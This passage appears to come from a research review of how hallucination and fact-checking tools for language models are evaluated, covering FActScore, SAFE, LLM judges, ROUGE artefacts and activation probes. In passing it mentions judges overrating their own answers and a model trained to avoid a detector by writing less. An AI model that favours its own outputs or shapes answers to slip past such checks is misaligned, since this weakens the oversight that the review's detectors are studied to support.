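None of these versions of FActScore had an error below 2 points for all three systems. Getting an error that low requires choosing the best version for each system, which can't be done for a new system without a human score. ChatGPT with Wikipedia judged single facts better than the Llama version, but most of its mistakes were approving facts it should have rejected, so they did not cancel out in the overall score. Both versions still ranked the three systems correctly, and their scores for 13 sets of biographies had a correlation of 0.99. FActScore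 is therefore better suited to comparing models than to deciding which sentence to delete.

### SAFE and its human raters

SAFE, which Google DeepMind released in 2024, checks answers against Google Search results instead of Wikipedia. It uses a language model to split an answer into facts, rewrite each fact to make sense on its own, and discard irrelevant ones. The model then sends up to five search queries per fact and decides whether the results support the fact.

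VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* reports that SAFE agreed with human raters on 72 per cent of about 16,000 facts. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right 76 times. If every shared answer was right, SAFE would be right on about 93 per cent of all facts and the raters on at most 79 per cent. Both figures are upper limits because some shared answers could be wrong. VentureBeat does not identify who settled the 100 disagreements or what evidence they used. An adjudicator who saw SAFE's search results but no equally detailed case for the human rating might have favoured SAFE.

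DeepMind's researchers described this performance as "superhuman". The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that the word might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker. Song's doctoral thesis, *Advancing AI Factuality via Comprehensive Evaluation*, lends his distinction some support. It found that experts judged factual accuracy better than crowd workers, who tended to favour superficial qualities such as conciseness.

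Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, compared three automated fact-checkers with human judgements. Three annotators with full internet access each judged 786 facts from biographies, and the majority verdict became the label. FActScore's automated checker agreed with the labels on 70.0 per cent of the facts, SAFE on 84.5 per cent, and the researchers' own system, BAFE, on 89.3 per cent. BAFE checks Wikipedia first and runs a single Google search for any fact it cannot confirm there. It took 7 minutes per answer, compared with nearly 29 for SAFE.

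SAFE's higher agreement here is consistent with the idea that many of the disagreements in DeepMind's test were the raters' mistakes, although the two tests used different sets of labels. FActScore's agreement is lower partly because of retrieval failures. For example, its checker rejected the true statement that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* because the Wikipedia page it consulted was about an actor, Lanny Flaherty.

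High agreement with annotators does not prove that a checker can find errors. In biographies that Zhao and colleagues later collected from GPT-4o, BAFE rated 90.5 to 94.5 per cent of the facts as supported. If a similar share of the 786 facts was supported, a program that approved everything would have matched the annotators about as often as BAFE did. Recall on false facts would be a better measure for anyone using these systems to remove errors.

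Errors can also arise when claims are extracted, before the search begins. In *VeriFact* (2025), four annotators examined 451 facts that SAFE had extracted and found 12.7 per cent incomplete. About half of these incomplete facts had lost a condition. A checker that receives "the treatment works" instead of "the treatment works in adults under 40" may reject a true claim or approve one that was not in the answer. Song reports that annotators preferred VeriScore, a system with improved claim extraction, to FActScore and SAFE in 93 per cent of cases, though this figure does not measure how often its verdicts are right.

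### Specialists who miss planted errors

The long research reports that AI agents now write are harder to check than biographies. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited specialists with PhD-level knowledge to check such reports. Each specialist proposed questions in areas where they had published, then chose the reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the claims they checked were hidden tests with known answers. The researchers made most of these by altering a real sentence, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification.

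The specialists were right on only 60.8 per cent of the hidden claims, even though they had to pass these tests to be paid in full. Four in five of the claims contained a planted error, so at least about half of the specialists' mistakes were on false claims. If their labels had become a benchmark, its label ceiling would have been very low, and a more accurate checker would have had correct answers marked wrong.

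Huang and colleagues then had the specialists settle disagreements instead. Whenever an AI checker disagreed with the current label, it had to submit evidence, and the specialist decided which side had the better case. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims was 90.9 per cent. People who often miss an error on their own can apparently recognise it when shown the evidence.

The researchers' own checker, DeepFact-Eval, reads whole documents instead of search snippets and asks follow-up questions about each one. It was 27.5 points more accurate than SAFE on the resulting benchmark. AI checkers had proposed changes to the benchmark's labels, so the benchmark may favour systems that work similarly. However, Huang and colleagues also report that DeepFact-Eval scored close to the maximum on outside datasets, where this could not have helped it. Most fake news classifiers lost much of their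 accuracy on outside datasets, but DeepFact-Eval looks for evidence instead of relying on wording.

### Language models as judges

A language model can also judge an answer as a whole. Some judges receive a reference answer or search results, while others rely on what they learned in training. Many researchers worry that a judge will favour its own answers.

Badshah (2026), in *SAGE*, describes a judge that searches the web, summarises what it finds and uses the summary to plan its next search. When GPT-3.5 judged its own answers to questions from AmbigQA this way, it rated 64 per cent as correct, close to the 63 per cent obtained by comparing the answers' wording with reference answers. Without search, it rated 81 per cent as correct. *SAGE* (2025) attributes the difference to "self-enhancement bias".

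Apart from favouritism, a model may approve its own wrong answers because the false information that produced them also affects its judgement. Results from Min and colleagues suggest that models are lenient towards other models' answers too. Without access to Wikipedia, ChatGPT overstated the accuracy of its own biographies by 32 points and that of InstructGPT's by 40, although InstructGPT had made more errors, which left more room for overrating. To isolate favouritism, researchers would have to compare a judge's error rate on its own answers with its error rate on equally accurate answers from an unrelated model.

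A judge that overrates its own answers can still be useful for ranking them, because adding the same amount to every score does not change AUC. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detection methods on 600 answers from four small models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters). The best method, which asked the model to evaluate its own answer, had an AUC of 0.688. Three other methods, including a separate language-model judge, tended to rate correct answers as more suspicious than wrong ones. These results are weak evidence about much larger judges, but they are a good reason to test a judge on the model whose answers it will grade.

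### How a grading rule inflated the scores

To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers are wrong. Many have used ROUGE, a measure of shared wording designed for summaries. One version finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both the answer and a reference answer, and calculates precision and recall from its length. Researchers commonly count an answer as a hallucination if its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is below 0.3.

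Suppose the reference answer is "Canberra" and a model replies "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which lies between Sydney and Melbourne". Only one of the reply's 12 words matches the reference, so precision is 1/12, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.15. ROUGE therefore classifies this correct reply as a hallucination. If the reference is "14 July 1789" and the model answers "15 July 1789", two of the three words match and the wrong answer passes with an F1 of 0.67.

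*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares ROUGE with a language-model judge, GPT-4o mini, on 200 answers that people had also graded. Only 40 per cent of the answers that ROUGE marked as wrong really were wrong, compared with 74 per cent for the judge. The sample probably makes ROUGE look worse than usual, because it was chosen to include many answers on which the two methods disagreed.

The researchers then graded six detectors again using the judge. One of them, perplexity, treats an answer as suspicious if the model gave its words a low probability. Another, semantic entropy, has the model answer the same question ten times, groups answers with the same meaning, and calculates

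H = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. If all ten answers mean the same thing, H is 0. If they fall into many groups, H is high, which suggests that the model is unsure.

The largest drop was for perplexity on answers that a Mistral model gave to questions from Google searches, where AUC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9 per cent drop, but it divides by the lower figure. Relative to the starting score, the drop is 31 per cent, and the detector lost about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing. With a Llama model, however, average AUC over three datasets rose slightly, from 0.715 to 0.725 for perplexity and from 0.751 to 0.760 for semantic entropy. The results show that ROUGE is unreliable for this purpose, but not that all the detectors fail.

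### When answer length is a real clue

ROUGE penalises long answers, so any detector that responds to length scores well under it. The scores of one detector, Eigenscore, correlated with answer length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Length alone also worked as a detector when the judge graded the answers. The average length of several answers to the same question had an AUC of 0.713 for Mistral, second only to semantic entropy at 0.732. For Llama its AUC was 0.721, behind all but one of the five detectors in that comparison.

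This resembles the simple word counts that nearly matched transformers on ISOT, but length may have some real connection with accuracy. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths, and the share of supported facts fell from 94.5 per cent at 100 words to 90.5 per cent at 500.

Zhao and colleagues found little sign that early mistakes lead to further ones, contrary to what *The Illusion of Progress* suggests. When they put a false detail in the first sentence and let GPT-4o continue, 91.2 per cent of the later facts were supported, compared with 90.8 per cent after a true first sentence. They concluded that the model uses its most reliable knowledge first and then has to add less reliable details.

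Length matters even more if one error makes a whole answer count as a hallucination. If each fact has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that an answer contains an error is about 10 per cent with 10 facts and about 39 per cent with 50. A developer could reasonably use length to decide which answers to check first, but length cannot show which statement is false, and a model trained to avoid the detector could write less.

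### Probes and the dispute over truth

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every word as a list of numbers, called activations. To train a probe, researchers run the model on statements or answers labelled as true or false, record the activations at a chosen layer, and fit a classifier to them. The simplest probe is a logistic regression:

P(error) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

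Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights and b is a learned constant. The probe takes little compute because it requires no search or extra answers, but only someone with access to the model's activations can use it.

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe called SAPLMA and proposed that a model's activations encode whether a statement is true, so the model may "know" when it is producing a falsehood. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann disputed this. They found that SAPLMA's accuracy fell to chance when they negated the test statements, according to *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025). The probe might have learned a property such as "true and contains no negation", which is indistinguishable from truth in any training data without negated statements.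 FEVER's classifiers had a similar weakness, since they learned to associate "did not" with false claims.

Collin Burns and colleagues developed another kind of probe, which needs no labels. It looks for a pattern in the activations that gives a statement and its negation opposite values, since if one is true the other is false. Levinstein and Herrmann objected that other properties also fit this description, such as whether a sentence contains a negation, and they found that the probe had learned to recognise that instead of truth.

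Other results also suggest that activations contain useful information. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that true and false statements form a linear structure inside large models, and that the relevant patterns lie in the upper third of the layers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, found something similar when they trained probes on different layers of Llama 3.3, which has 80 layers. On the HaluBench test, AUC rose from 0.741 at layer 16 to 0.898 at layer 68. Better results in later layers do not refute Levinstein and Herrmann's objection, because a cue that merely accompanies truth could also become easier to read there, so tests on new kinds of data are better evidence.

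### A rule that looks only at the task

RAGTruth is a dataset of 17,790 responses that six language models wrote from source material. Human annotators marked the parts that the source material did not support. The models had three tasks: answering questions, summarising news, and describing a business from structured data such as its address and opening hours. Dubanowska and colleagues noticed that the smallest Llama 2 model hallucinated in 86 per cent of its business descriptions, but in 52 per cent of its answers to questions and 46 per cent of its summaries.

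They therefore tried a rule that flags every business description and nothing else, and its AUC was 0.71. Published scores for SAPLMA and for ReDeEP, a more complicated detector, were between 0.70 and 0.75. ReDeEP estimates how far an answer draws on the supplied document and how far on what the model learned in training. Within single tasks, ReDeEP's AUC was 0.64 for questions, 0.58 for summaries and 0.40 for business descriptions. Its AUC for the whole dataset was higher because that score also depends on comparisons between answers from different tasks, and a detector can get many of those right just by recognising the task. A simple probe could identify business descriptions perfectly from the model's activations.

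ISOT had the same problem, because its subject field gave away the label. A trivial rule exposed the problem in both cases, and RAGTruth had avoided it by reporting each task separately. Other pooled scores may be affected too. Cherif found that hallucination rates differed by a factor of 37 between subject areas, so part of the best method's AUC of 0.688 could come from recognising the subject.

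Unlike a publisher's style, the task is something a developer knows for certain, and it affects how often the model makes mistakes, so checking business descriptions first would be sensible. But knowing the task doesn't help anyone tell an accurate business description from an inaccurate one. Within each task, logistic regression on the activations had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.69. This suggests a modest ability to tell accurate outputs from inaccurate ones, unless there are further shortcuts inside each task.

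### From RAGTruth to SQuAD

Dubanowska and colleagues then trained or tuned detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, in which the model answers questions about passages from Wikipedia. Both columns of the table are for the same Llama 2 model.

| Detector | AUC on RAGTruth | AUC on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on activations | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.52 |
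| Classifier on features extracted from activations | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Random forest on activations | 0.70 | 0.50 |

All five performed about as well as guessing on SQuAD. Detectors trained on one RAGTruth task and tested on another also did poorly, with AUCs mostly between 0.45 and 0.59 and a best result of 0.65. ReDeEP has settings that developers must tune, although it is not trained on labels in the usual way. On a third dataset, Dolly, its AUC was 0.62 with settings chosen for Dolly and 0.50 with those chosen for RAGTruth.

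These drops are larger than most of the drops for fake news classifiers on unfamiliar publishers, and closer to those on entirely new datasets. As in those tests, the meaning of the labels also changed. RAGTruth's annotators looked for any unsupported detail, whereas for SQuAD a larger Llama model compared short answers with a reference. A probe that detects invented details in a long description may not detect a wrong answer to a simple question. Dubanowska and colleagues accept that their results do not prove a general detector is impossible, and they recommend looking for narrower, clearly defined errors.

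Belikova and Rykov (2026) explain in *Mycelium* that a detector's score depends heavily on the unit of text a dataset labels. Some datasets label whole answers, while others mark sentences, words or characters. In one example, the same prediction scored from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on the unit the annotators had marked and the metric used with it. Two published scores may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the detectors.

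### Detectors that could see the answer

Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 22 detection methods on six datasets, with Llama 3.3 as the main model. They report that in four of the datasets, the model does not write its own answer. The prompt contains both a correct answer and a wrong one, so a detector may only need to pick up differences between the two texts.

The researchers who developed the DRIFT probe also built a control that compares the wording of the wrong answer with that of the reference answer and uses nothing from inside the model. The control's AUC was 0.98 on HaluEval, a widely used dataset of general questions. Six of the 22 methods tested scored at least 0.86 on the same dataset, and two of them scored 1.00. When the model wrote its own answers to the HaluEval questions, DRIFT's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.62.

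This is the closest counterpart to the test in which BERT judged FEVER claims without seeing the evidence. In both, a program without the supposedly essential information did nearly as well as programs that had it. But the artefact explains only the high scores. Most of the 22 methods scored near chance on HaluEval even with both answers in the prompt, so they missed even the easy cue.

On HaluBench, which the researchers class as a test of freely written answers, the SAPLMA and DRIFT probes both had an AUC of 0.91 with Llama 3.3 and averaged 0.88 over twelve models from six families. SAPLMA had scored only 0.54 on HaluEval, so its success on HaluBench did not depend on a general ability to exploit artefacts. However, the text-only control reached 0.77 on HaluBench, although the paper elsewhere describes it as near chance on such datasets. The probes' real advantage should therefore be measured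 against the control rather than chance, and at 0.14 it is still substantial.

On RAGTruth, the paper reports that every method had an AUC between 0.43 and 0.57 and that none was significantly better than chance. Its main table does not quite match, since it lists 0.78 for one method and 0.39 for another. SAPLMA scored 0.46, far below the 0.75 that Dubanowska and colleagues found. There are several possible reasons for the difference:

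- The sample was small. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 items and describe holding out a fifth of them for testing. On 100 items with this mix of labels, a program that guessed could easily score anywhere from 0.38 to 0.62, so the test could have missed a weak signal.
- The paper describes its RAGTruth material as news and questions. If it left out the business descriptions, the detectors could not use the shortcut that had raised the earlier scores.
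- RAGTruth's answers come from six other models. If the researchers used those answers and their labels, Llama 3.3 was reading another model's text, and its activations could not show whether the writer had been unsure.

The last possibility would make the test unfair to probes, whose main appeal is that they use the internal activations of the model that makes the mistake. Fake news classifiers have no comparable source of information, because they use only what a writer published and how people responded.

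### What carries over to a new dataset

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also trained DRIFT on each dataset and tested it on the others. These are some of the results, again for Llama 3.3.

| Training dataset | Test dataset | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| HaluBench | HaluBench | 0.80 |
| HaluEval | HaluBench | 0.73 |
| HaluBench | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.60 |
| HaluBench | RAGTruth | 0.52 |
| MedHallu (medical questions) | HaluBench | 0.33 |
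| RAGTruth | HaluBench | 0.31 |

A probe trained on HaluEval, which has ready-made answers, reached 0.73 on HaluBench, which the paper classes as freely written. This is the best transfer in the paper's table, and it contradicts the paper's conclusion that probes transfer well between datasets of the same kind but fail between those with ready-made answers and those with freely written ones. The probe had learned something that also helped on HaluBench, but the text-only control scored 0.77 there, so this could have been either a sign of error or a difference in wording.

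The last two results are worse than guessing. After training on RAGTruth, DRIFT gave the correct answer the more suspicious score in 69 per cent of the HaluBench pairs. Fake news classifiers trained on one Kaggle dataset made similar errors on Buzzfeed's stories. A developer could reverse such a detector's scores, but would need labels for the new data to know that they needed reversing.

A company that runs its own model can get those labels more easily than a platform that moderates news. It can collect the model's answers to real users, have people check a sample, and train a probe on the same kind of answers the probe will later judge. It would have to repeat this work after replacing the model, because a probe's weights apply only to the activations of one model. The average AUC of 0.88 on HaluBench came from training a separate probe for each of the twelve models, so it is good evidence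 that the method works on many models, but not that a trained probe would work on a new one.
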